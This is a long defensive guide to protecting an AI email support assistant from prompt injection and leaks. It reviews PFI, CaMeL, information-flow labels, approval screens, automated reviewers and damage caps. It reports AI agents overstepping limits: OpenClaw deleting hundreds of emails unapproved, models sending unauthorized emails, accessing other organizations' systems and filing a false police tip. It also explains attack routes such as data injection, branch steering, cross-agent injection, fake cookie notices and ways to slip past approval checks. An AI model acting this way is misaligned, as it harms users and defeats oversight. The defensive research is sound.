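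Willison warns that attackers can use any tool able to make a web request to send out stolen data, including one that only loads an image or offers the user a link. He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found such attacks. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route the data took. But when a company combines tools from several suppliers, nobody makes these fixes because no single vendor is responsible for the combination.

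In the support inbox, a draft can therefore leak data while it waits for approval. If the helpdesk displays the draft with images and live links, opening it could trigger a request to an attacker's server before the employee approves or rejects it. Showing drafts as plain text with links disabled prevents this.

### Labels that follow the data

The trifecta and the Rule of Two apply to a whole session, so an agent that has read one hostile message and one private record counts as dangerous even if its next email contains neither. Information-flow control, an older idea from computer security, is more precise. The host labels each piece of data when it enters the system, passes the label on to anything made from that data, and checks the label before the data goes out.

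A label can record who may read the data, which protects confidentiality, and whether an outsider could have influenced it, which protects integrity. When the assistant combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label. For Mallory's ticket:

Readers of the reply = readers of Dana's record ∩ readers of Mallory's ticket

{Dana, staff} ∩ {Mallory, staff} = {staff}

Mallory isn't in the resulting set, so the host blocks the reply to her. If the assistant had used only Mallory's own order, the set would have been {Mallory, staff} and the host would have sent it. A rule based on the recipient alone would have allowed both emails or blocked both.

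Every word in a language model's context can affect every word it writes, so it is hard to tell what a reply came from. A cautious host has to assume that it depends on everything the model has read. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) instead uses a second model to judge the finished text. The company registers each sensitive record with its owner and the people allowed to receive it. Before any outgoing call, the second model compares the message with the relevant records and returns one word, "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". This could catch a paraphrase of Dana's record that a text search would miss, but the decision again depends on a model. Other designs limit what each model reads.

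### Prompt Flow Integrity

Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, divide the agent in two. The trusted agent receives the user's request and can use all the tools. The untrusted agent reads outside text and, by default, has no tools. Their system, PFI, connects the two as follows:

1. A tool returns some data, and PFI checks its source, such as the sender of an email. Unless somebody has marked the source as trusted, the data counts as untrusted.
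2. PFI stores the untrusted text separately and gives the trusted agent only a placeholder, such as #DATA0.
3. If the trusted agent needs a fact from the text, it asks a new untrusted agent and specifies the form of the answer, for example a date and a location.
4. PFI turns each part of the answer into another placeholder.
5. The trusted agent can use placeholders in a tool call, and PFI inserts the real values just before the call runs. If the untrusted agent couldn't have made that call itself, PFI first shows the user the value, its source and where it is about to go.
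6. If the trusted agent has to follow instructions in the outside text, such as an installation guide, PFI asks the user whether to trust the text. Only then does the trusted agent read it.

Mallory's hidden instruction would reach only the untrusted agent, which can't look up Dana or send anything. Mallory could still do harm without an instruction, by quoting Dana's order number as her own. Kim and colleagues call this data injection, where false information misleads an agent doing its normal job. PFI would catch it in step 5, because looking up an order with a number from an untrusted email is a privileged call.

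But an honest customer's order number also comes from an untrusted email, so PFI would raise a warning about the lookup on nearly every ticket, and perhaps about the reply as well. The company could reduce the warnings by trusting certain senders. In their tests, Kim and colleagues trusted all mail from the company's domain. Under that rule, if an employee forwarded Mallory's complaint to the assistant, her text would arrive from a trusted address.

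Kim and colleagues tested PFI on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, ten of which they changed to involve untrusted data, and added 97 data injection attacks to the benchmark's planted instructions. A task counted as attacked if an attack on it succeeded. Each cell gives the result without PFI and then with it:

| Model | Tasks attacked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.4% → 0% | 81.4% → 61.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.9% → 0% | 63.9% → 48.5% |
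| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.2% → 0% | 80.4% → 64.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.4% → 0% | 64.9% → 47.4% |

On a second benchmark, 19 tasks that involved running shell commands, the share of tasks attacked fell from at least 94.7% to zero for every model, and the share completed fell by 5 to 21 percentage points.

PFI's attack success rates of zero depend on how users respond to its warnings. Kim and colleagues counted an attack as stopped whenever PFI warned about it, because the user might then refuse. PFI raised an average of 1.49 warnings per AgentDojo task, compared with 4.11 for an agent that asked before every tool call. At PFI's rate, a support inbox with 200 tickets a day would produce about 300 warnings a day, and an employee who approved them without reading would lose much of the protection.

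The lost tasks may be easier to recover. Of 108 tasks that PFI caused the models to fail, 76% failed because the trusted agent used placeholders incorrectly or asked the untrusted agent a poor question. The four models date from 2024, so newer ones might make fewer of these errors. PFI also took 63% longer per AgentDojo task and used 91% more tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, finds that such overheads are common in this kind of defense and limit its use where speed matters. A delay of a few seconds matters less for email than for live chat.

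### CaMeL

CaMeL, another design from 2025, goes further by fixing the whole plan before any model reads outside text. It builds on a proposal Willison made in 2023 for separating a privileged model from a quarantined one. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a short Python program for the task.
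2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, stores each tool's result in a variable. The planning model never sees the contents.
3. Where the task requires understanding some text, the program passes it to a quarantined model that has no tools. The answer goes into another variable.
4. The interpreter keeps a record for each value of where it came from and what may happen to it. CaMeL calls these permissions capabilities.
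5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the values against a security policy.

For a support ticket, the company would set the task and the planning model might write this:

```
message = read_ticket("4182")
number  = ask("Which order is this about?", message)
order   = get_order(number)
reply   = ask("Answer the customer from this order.",
              message, order)
send_email(to=message.sender, body=reply)
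```

Here `ask` calls the quarantined model. If Mallory's message contains an instruction to forward twenty tickets, nothing happens, because the order of calls is already fixed and the program has no step that forwards tickets.

But fixing the plan in advance doesn't protect Dana. Mallory can give Dana's order number, or hide text that makes the quarantined model return it. The program then runs as written and emails Dana's order to Mallory. The capabilities have to prevent this. Dana's order record lists only Dana and the staff as permitted readers, the reply inherits that restriction, and a policy on send_email blocks sending it to anyone else.

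An attacker can also influence which part of a plan runs. If the plan issues a refund when a parcel arrives damaged, the attacker only has to write that hers did. Researchers call this branch steering, though in a support inbox it's hard to tell from an ordinary lie. The company needs the same remedy for both, such as a refund limit or a request for a photo.

Peters-Gill and colleagues relay a criticism that the records kept by CaMeL's interpreter can also be incomplete, because they sometimes miss indirect influence. For example, a program might set a variable to "approved" only if an untrusted email contains a certain phrase. The interpreter may label the variable as trusted because the word "approved" comes from the trusted program, even though the email determined the variable's value.

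### Tests of CaMeL in 2026

Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo so that an orchestrating agent passes work to specialized agents for email, calendars, files and so on. They ran 949 attack cases with each of five models, first without CaMeL and then with CaMeL inside every agent. They also tested multi-CaMeL, their own extension, which protects the messages between agents. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded:

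| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL made a large difference for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It made little difference for the two strongest models because these attacks almost never succeeded against them even without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the absence of successful attacks on GPT-5.5 does not mean it is immune, because participants in a large public competition successfully attacked every leading model tested.

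The team measured the effect on task completion using 112 industrial maintenance tasks from a separate benchmark. CaMeL reduced completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models and 13.4 points for the two strongest. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures arose because the planning model had to write its whole program before receiving any data, so it couldn't add a step when a result required one. The team also had to specify the exact format of every tool's output in advance, because the planning model writes code to handle results it never receives.

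These tests ran CaMeL without any security policies, so they measured only the benefit of fixing the plan in advance. Without those policies, the support program above would have sent Dana's order to Mallory. Ilia Shumailov, one of the authors, also helped design CaMeL.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested CaMeL alongside other defenses. A recent model with no defense resisted every attack in a selection of existing cases. On newly generated cases, 17.5% of attacks succeeded without a defense and 2.5% with CaMeL, but the agent with CaMeL completed only 27.5% of its tasks. PromptArmor, which screens incoming text for injected instructions, allowed 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of tasks. All the figures are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases, so the security gap between CaMeL and PromptArmor may be only two attacks. The gap in completed tasks is too large to attribute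 to the small sample. A filter like PromptArmor gives no guarantee against attacks it fails to recognize, but a company that needs most of its tickets answered could reasonably prefer it.

### Several agents, and agents that use a browser

The few attacks in the table that got past CaMeL all crossed from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated the problem separately with GPT-5.2. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. One agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction to email them to an outside address. The orchestrating agent pasted the summary into its request to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model added the email to its program.

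Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules, but untrusted data had become a trusted instruction as it passed between them. Multi-CaMeL prevents this by separating every request into an instruction and a set of data values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. A support assistant that asks a second agent to summarize a customer's correspondence needs the same separation, even if the second agent has no mail credential.

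CaMeL is harder to apply to agents that use a browser. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking. The planning model has no access to the screen, so its programs have to cover whatever might appear. They averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches on AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models working without the restriction.

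The fixed plan still stopped attackers from adding new actions, but Foerster and colleagues found that a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement could redirect the agent. The plan already included a step for closing cookie notices, and the model reading the screen pointed to the fake one. CaMeL's policies are little help here because a click, unlike a call to send_email, has no recipient or body to check. A company that wants to track where its data goes therefore has good reason to give the assistant a mail tool instead of access to webmail.

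### When labels block too much

Labels only get stricter as an agent works, a problem security researchers call label creep. Suppose the support assistant keeps one long memory for all its tickets. Once it has read Dana's record and Mallory's, a cautious host must treat anything the assistant writes as if it could contain both. The permitted readers are then {staff}, and the host blocks replies to every customer, including Dana's about her own parcel.

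*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates how labels spread among groups of agents. The simulation used random tasks of up to 20 tool calls, some of which returned sensitive data, and involved no language models. The researchers measured the share of calls that either introduced a sensitive label or ran under one, since a strict policy might block those calls. This share is a proxy for lost work, so the results are more useful for comparing designs than for estimating how many real tasks would fail.

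Splitting the work among more agents reduced the spread of labels because each agent read less. Assigning the sensitive tools to a few agents also helped, as did connecting agents directly, which kept data from passing through other agents. But direct connections are hard to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, 5 agents have 10 connections and 20 agents have 190. Even the best arrangement didn't stop the labels from spreading, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to relax the labels.

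A support inbox can avoid most label creep because its tickets are separate jobs. If the host starts each ticket with an empty context and no shared memory, the labels from Dana's ticket don't carry over to other tickets. Some tickets involve two customers, for example when the warehouse packs both their orders in one box, and someone has to decide what each may learn about the other. An employee can approve that reply, or the company can decide in advance that the assistant may tell both customers the new delivery date but not each other's name or address.

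## Asking a person, or another model, before acting

Many of the controls described so far leave the final decision to an employee. Progent and PFI prompt the employee about calls they can't clear, Meta's Rule of Two requires supervision for an agent with all three risky properties, and Maya's settings require approval for every reply. These checks protect Dana only if the host waits for the employee's answer and the employee reads the message before giving it.

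### A confirmation rule the agent lost

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. According to Windows Central, she told it "don't action until I tell you to". The routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and reading it filled the model's context, the limited amount of text it can work with at once. To make room, OpenClaw compacted the session, replacing earlier text with a shorter version. By Yue's account, that version left out her instruction, and the agent started deleting emails.

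She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was running on and ended its processes. By then, hundreds of emails were gone.

Yue wasn't certain about every detail. She had earlier removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files and wondered whether she had missed one. Either way, her confirmation rule was only text in the model's context. If the host had blocked every delete call without a recorded approval, the mail would have been safe regardless of what was lost from that context.

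The agent later produced an apology and saved a "hard rule" to its memory about getting explicit approval. A saved note may last longer than a chat message, but it works only if the model follows it. For the company with the support inbox, the more useful lessons are to test the assistant on a mailbox as large as the real one and to make sure somebody can block its account from a phone.

### What the employee needs to see

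An approval screen for an email should show every recipient, including those in cc and bcc, the complete body, and attachments the employee can open. Many products show much less. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a 2026 comparison of approval designs, notes that a bare "Allow this action?" leaves the user "essentially guessing". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a plain summary, a color showing how hard the action is to undo, and a "Modify" button beside "Approve" and "Reject". A summary helps but can't replace the message, because the model may leave out the detail that is wrong.

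Even the complete message can look harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". A planted note makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks to send the auditor that file. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all fine. The employee can recognize the problem only by knowing where the file's contents came from. The same is true of Mallory's reply with Dana's order in it.

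Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them malicious:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instruction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
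| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The statement on the last screen told the volunteer that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, but didn't label this a violation. Most of the improvement came from showing more facts, and the extra benefit of the statement is uncertain. After adjustment, the statement reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

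Better screens also take longer to read. At 33 seconds each, reviewing 200 replies a day would take an employee about 1 hour 50 minutes, compared with 54 minutes using the short description. Half the requests in the study were malicious, so the volunteers had far more practice at finding bad ones than an employee who might see one a month.

Adding the agent's own reasons for an action is riskier. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests showing them in an expandable panel, whereas Hossain and colleagues build their statement from recorded tool calls and never from the agent's account. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports an experiment that supports the second approach. Researchers secretly instructed an agent to argue for one of two reasonable options at several points in an analysis. The 50 analysts who worked with it chose its option 86% of the time, compared with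 about 50% expected if it had no influence. The experiment didn't test email approval, but an employee who reads the agent's case for a reply before reading the reply itself could be swayed in the same way.

### Tying the approval to one message

After the employee clicks "Approve", the host has to make sure that the message it sends is the one the employee read. It can do this by storing a record with a digest, a short code computed from the message that changes if anything in the message changes:

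```
digest = sha256(to, cc, bcc, subject, body,
                attachment_contents)

approval = { ticket: "4182", digest: digest,
             approved_by: "luis",
             expires: "15:30", uses: 1 }
```

Just before sending, the host computes the digest again. If it differs from the stored one, or if the approval has expired or already been used, the host returns the message to the employee. The digest covers the attachments' contents because an agent that can save files could replace a file and keep its name. If the employee edits the reply before approving it, the host computes the digest from the edited version.

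The expiry matters because the facts can change. Luis might approve a reply at noon saying that Dana's parcel is lost, and Dana might write at one o'clock to say it has arrived. The host should cancel the approval when a new message reaches the ticket, even if the time limit hasn't passed. If nobody answers the request, it is safest for the agent to pause, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends.

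The agent must also be unable to approve its own actions, which is easy to get wrong with an email assistant. If the host sends "Click here to approve" to the support inbox, the assistant can read the link and perhaps open it. An agent with a browser could press the button on any approval page where an employee is still signed in. If the host accepts "yes" in a chat, a customer's email containing "Luis has approved this" may be enough to mislead the model. The employee should confirm through their own sign-in, on a page that none of the agent's tools can reach, and the confirmation should go directly to the code that sends the mail.

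### One message, a batch, a session or always

Approvals also differ in how much they cover:

| Approval covers | What the employee has read | Main weakness | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message | That message | Repetition makes people careless | Refunds, complaints, unusual requests |
| A batch | All the messages, or a template and a list of recipients | One bad message can hide among forty good ones | The same delay notice to many customers |
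| A session | None of the messages, since the agent hasn't written them yet | Text that arrives later can steer the agent | Reading and drafting |
| Always | None of them | Nobody looks again unless there is a review | Harmless actions, such as reading the open ticket |

Approving a batch of emails can be as strict as approving each one separately if the approval record holds a digest of every email. If the agent can add messages to the batch after approval, it is effectively a session approval.

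*When Should Users Check?* (2025) interviewed eight people about agents that work through long tasks. Seven were dissatisfied with confirming only at the end, but one also said that if they had to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself." Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often in complex tasks. Supervising an agent this way works for code, where a developer can usually reverse a bad edit, but interrupting it after it has sent an email is too late.

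Users tend to choose "always allow" for more actions over time, because every prompt gives them a reason to. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those rules were broad enough to permit nearly any command. For example, a rule that allows every command beginning with "python" also allows any program written in Python. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

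*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links this habit to actual damage. Of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, 80 involved users who had turned off prompts, and 31 involved prompts that didn't make the effect clear. One such prompt was for running `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but can run whatever code the script contains. The sample includes only reported problems, so it can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong.

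### Leaving a draft for the user to send

The company can instead have the assistant write a draft for an employee to send. With Anthropic's Gmail connector, Claude can either save a draft or ask for approval and then send the message itself.

When the agent writes a draft, the employee sees it in the mail program that will send it, with the real recipient fields, and can edit it before clicking "Send". The host doesn't need to store an approval or match it to a message, because the click sends whatever is on the screen. Sending also takes deliberate effort, whereas an approval prompt interrupts the employee, who can dismiss it fastest by answering "yes".

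Drafts are slower, though, and they accumulate. An employee who finds 150 on Monday may send them as carelessly as someone approving prompts, and some drafts will answer questions that customers have since resolved. For a support inbox, the arrangement described earlier, where drafts stay in the helpdesk and a separate program sends them after approval, combines most of the advantages of both methods.

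### What the 93% figure shows

Users accept 93% of an agent's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (25 March 2026). This is the best-known figure on approval fatigue, but the article gives no sample size, period or method for it. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa repeat the figure but attribute it to one vendor. By August, Anthropic was giving the rate as 97%.

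A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Let d be the share of prompts that are dangerous, s the share of safe prompts that users approve, and u the share of dangerous prompts that they approve:

Approval rate = (1 − d) × s + d × u

The 93% approval rate doesn't show whether reviewers are excellent or useless. If 7% of prompts are dangerous, a perfect reviewer (s = 1, u = 0) approves 93%. If only 0.1% are dangerous, a reviewer who approves all of those and rejects 7% of the safe ones also approves 93%. The rate also comes from people reviewing shell commands and file changes, and employees may pay more or less attention when reviewing customer email.

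The August article has better evidence, because it describes an experiment that measured how often people refuse a dangerous command. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were under evaluation but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

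This is strong evidence that people stop reading approval prompts, but the rate may not apply elsewhere. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so approving a bad command had no consequences for them. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, since it was replacing these prompts with an automatic check. Still, low stakes alone can't easily explain the decline from 17% to 5% within a session, because the stakes didn't change.

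Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections were probably about taste rather than danger. But a plan gives the user something to disagree with, which suggests asking employees about a few substantive decisions, such as whether to offer Dana a refund, rather than about every lookup.

### Giving an agent permission to share data

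Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, studied standing permissions directly. They recruited 205 people in the United States, removed two for invalid responses, and asked the rest to train an imaginary assistant. In each of 20 scenarios, participants chose whether the assistant should always share certain data with certain tools, share it this time, refuse this time, or never share it. Five scenarios included data that the task didn't need, and participants saw a warning with every question that this could happen.

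Wu and colleagues report that 95.1% of participants chose "always share" at least once, but also that 82.8% let the agent share automatically at least once. They don't explain the difference. The lower figure matches their result for scenarios with only necessary data, so it may exclude the other five scenarios.

Almost all participants (97.0%) at some point shared data that the task didn't need, and 90% did so in at least 15.4% of the requests they saw. They shared unneeded data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the task needed it, and still shared it about 38% of the time when they correctly judged it unnecessary. An agent that presents a customer's full record as necessary for a reply will therefore often get it.

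The participants showed some concern about risk, withholding Social Security numbers in 46.3% of cases where the task needed them. For email tools at work, 27.7% of their choices were "always share", while 53.6% allowed sharing once and asked for another prompt next time. Since the study used hypothetical data and questions about privacy to make people cautious, real users could well share more.

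As a remedy, Wu and colleagues propose a model that learns a user's preferences and answers on the user's behalf. It predicted participants' decisions with 85.1% accuracy, or 94.4% when it was highly confident. But accuracy here means agreement with the participant, and someone who shares too much needs a check that sometimes disagrees with them.

### Letting another model approve

Anthropic and OpenAI have both built such a check for their coding agents. A second model assesses whether a proposed action is dangerous and whether the user asked for it, rather than predicting what the user would click. The check lets routine calls through and stops risky ones.

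In Claude Code's auto mode, as Anthropic describes it, a call goes through these steps:

1. Ordinary code passes tools that only read, and edits to files inside the project.
2. A model gives everything else a quick yes-or-no check, with an instruction to block when in doubt.
3. If the quick check blocks a call, the model looks again and reasons at length before deciding.
4. If it still blocks the call, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way.
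5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide.

The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of those calls. This prevents the agent's explanations from influencing the checker's decision and text planted in a web page from reaching the checker through a tool result.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version for Codex, in which a model reviews only the actions that would leave a sandbox. In the paper's example of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found another way to proceed after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, whereas with manual approval it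 would have stopped 720 times.

That reviewer approves about 99% of requests, a higher share than the people in Anthropic's data. What matters is which requests it refuses:

| Test | Risky actions missed | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: 10,000 real calls by Anthropic staff | Not measured | 0.4% |
| Claude Code: 52 real cases of the agent exceeding its instructions | 17% | Not measured |
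| Claude Code: 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Claude Code: the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% | Not measured |
| Claude Code: outside attackers' tests, after improvements | 7%, down from 12% | Not measured |
| Codex: invented cases of the agent exceeding its instructions | 9.7% | Not measured |
| Codex: invented prompt injections | 0.7% | Not measured |
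| Codex: real requests that users had approved | Not measured | At most 0.9% |

The 17% is the only miss rate based on actions an agent had actually attempted, but it comes from just 52 cases. That is about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, a user who asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hadn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Similarly, in a support inbox, an employee who asks an assistant to "sort out Dana's complaint" hasn't agreed to let it promise Dana a full refund.

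Some of the evidence for these systems is weaker than it looks. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But with the permission checks switched off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was still 0.09%, so the models resisted nearly all attacks without the checks. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't requested was more common with manual approval (6.3%) than in auto mode (2.4%). Users chose their own mode, though, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

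### What these rates would mean for email

Suppose the assistant writes 200 replies a day and one in every 1,000 is harmful, which is one every five days. If the coding results applied to email, a checker that missed 17% of harmful replies would let one through about every 29 days and wrongly stop about one good reply a day. A tired employee who missed 86.4% would let one through about every six days. If their mistakes were unrelated, using both would extend the gap only from 29 days to 34. Having the employee read every reply the checker passes adds little unless the employee still pays attention.

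It makes more sense to have Luis review fewer messages. The per-call rule checks recipients, the checker passes plain answers about delivery dates, and Luis reads replies that mention money, contain an attachment or fail either check. With perhaps ten of these a day, he has time to spend the 33 seconds on each.

But the published design has a weakness when applied to email. Claude Code's checker doesn't receive tool results, and in a support inbox the customer's message and the order record are both tool results. If Mallory got the assistant to send her Dana's order, a checker built the same way would receive the lookup call and the reply but not the record showing whose order it was, so it might well approve the reply. Limiting lookups to the customer on the ticket, as described in the previous section, would prevent this without relying on a model's judgment.

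Anthropic says auto mode shouldn't replace a careful human reviewer where a mistake could damage critical systems. It calls switching to auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every prompt carefully. It also warns users of its Gmail connector that the automatic check can miss risky actions. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead its automatic reviewer into approving commands, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* guide says the reviewer is "not a deterministic security guarantee".

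Even so, automatic approval is spreading. Newer versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). On 22 October, Anthropic announced that the following week auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Maya's company has a Team plan, so if she hadn't chosen Manual mode and required approval for replies, a model might now be approving them.

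### Finding out whether anyone is reading

A company can't tell from its settings whether people review the agent's proposals before approving them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if people approve as a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than the policy says. It suggests measuring how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. An employee who approves 150-word replies in two seconds isn't reading them. A low rejection rate is harder to interpret, for the same reason as the 93%.

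Luis could get a clearer answer by planting errors. He could add one wrong reply a day to the queue, such as an answer to Dana containing another customer's address, and have the host block it even if the employee approves it. After a month he would have about 20 results, enough to tell an employee who catches nearly all of the errors from one who catches half. The errors should resemble the ones he worries about, since an employee who notices an odd recipient may still miss a wrong refund amount.

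If the results are poor, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating reviewers between tasks and having them do some of the work without AI. It also advises against assigning reviews to anyone who benefits from approval. In a support team, that includes an employee whose bonus depends on how many tickets they close, because they have to answer the ticket themselves each time they reject a reply.

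## How much damage scoping prevents

Even an attentive reviewer will approve a bad reply sooner or later. The damage then depends on how many more bad replies the assistant can send, who can receive them and what they can contain. This is the agent's blast radius, and a company can estimate it before anything goes wrong:

Expected damage = p × D

D = the sum of n × h × (1 − u) over every kind of action the agent can take

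Here p is the chance that, in a given period, the agent makes a serious error or someone compromises it. For each kind of action, n is the number of bad actions the agent takes before somebody stops it, h is the average harm from each, and u is the share of that harm the company can undo. The value of u is close to 1 for a message in the trash and 0 for a delivered email.

Scoping mostly reduces the damage from a failure, while a better model, a clearer task or a filter for injected text reduces the chance of one. If an agent has a 2% chance each month of a runaway that sends 1,440 emails, it sends an average of 28.8 bad emails a month. A model that is half as likely to fail lowers the average to 14.4, while a cap of 20 emails lowers it to 0.4 with the old model.

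The cap also works if the company's estimate of p is wrong, which is likely because nobody has a good estimate for a support inbox. Even without an attacker, p isn't zero. Claude Opus 4.6 sent unauthorized emails in Anthropic's tests when pushed to achieve narrow goals, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*.

### A runaway assistant in numbers

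Suppose Maya and Luis begin with a pilot. The assistant answers about 15 tickets a day from a support mailbox that holds 12,000 messages. Something goes wrong, and it sends six emails a minute, each to one person, for the four hours it takes somebody to notice:

6 × 60 × 4 = 1,440 emails

A cap of 20 emails in any 24 hours reduces this to 20, or fewer if the assistant has already answered some tickets that day. If the counter instead resets at midnight and the four hours include midnight, the cap allows 40.

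Detection may take longer than four hours. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that one of Anthropic's models submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026 and that, according to the police, Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accessed other organizations' systems in January, and Anthropic didn't find out until August. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model activity to find this incident and three others, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

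If nobody notices for 72 days, an assistant with a cap of 20 emails a day can send 20 × 72 = 1,440 bad emails, as many as the uncapped assistant sends in four hours. A company should notice a problem with its support inbox sooner than that, because customers complain and a flood of email is easier to spot than a single web form. But a cap also makes a problem harder to notice. The company should have the host alert Luis whenever the assistant reaches its limit, which wouldn't happen on a normal day of 15 tickets.

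The number of emails is also a poor measure of harm by itself. If a pointless thank-you note counts as 1 point of harm and an email revealing another customer's record counts as 100, then 1,440 thank-you notes total 1,440 points, while 20 leaked records total 2,000. These weights are invented, but with any reasonable set, a company would also have to limit what the emails can contain.

### Adding one limit at a time

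How much each limit helps depends on what went wrong. An assistant given a vague goal, such as "keep our customers happy", may email people who don't want to hear from it, as the AI Village agents did. An attacker using prompt injection wants the contents of the mailbox. An attacker with a stolen token can bypass the assistant.

The table assumes that one email can carry the text of 50 others. Each row keeps the limits from the rows above it:

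| Limit added | Vague goal | Prompt injection | Stolen token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,440 emails to anyone | All 12,000 messages leave in 40 minutes | Thief copies all 12,000 messages and can email anyone |
| Cap of 20 emails a day | 20 emails to anyone | Up to 1,000 messages leave | Same, but with 20 emails if the mail server enforces the cap |
| Recipients: only people with an open ticket | 20 emails to people who wrote in | Up to 1,000 messages, if the attacker has opened a ticket | No change if the host enforces the list |
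| Reading: only the folder of 15 open tickets | No change in the number of emails | The 15 open tickets | No change if the folder is in the same mailbox |
| Drafts only | Nothing goes out until an employee sends it | Whatever the employee fails to notice | Gmail: can still send. Microsoft 365: can't send, but can delete |

The cap helps most with the vague goal, where the harm grows with the number of emails. It helps much less against the injection, because an attacker can fit a lot of stolen text into one message. The recipient list doesn't stop Mallory, because she has opened a ticket. The folder limit protects best against her, reducing the possible loss from 1,000 messages to 15. Restricting lookups to the customer on the ticket would reduce it further, to messages Mallory wrote herself.

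Most of these limits don't restrict someone who steals the token, because the thief calls the mail provider directly and bypasses the host. The thief isn't held to the assistant's six emails a minute, and can read the mailbox without sending anything. To limit the thief, the company has to set the cap in the mail system and move the pilot's tickets to a separate mailbox, with a credential that covers only that mailbox.

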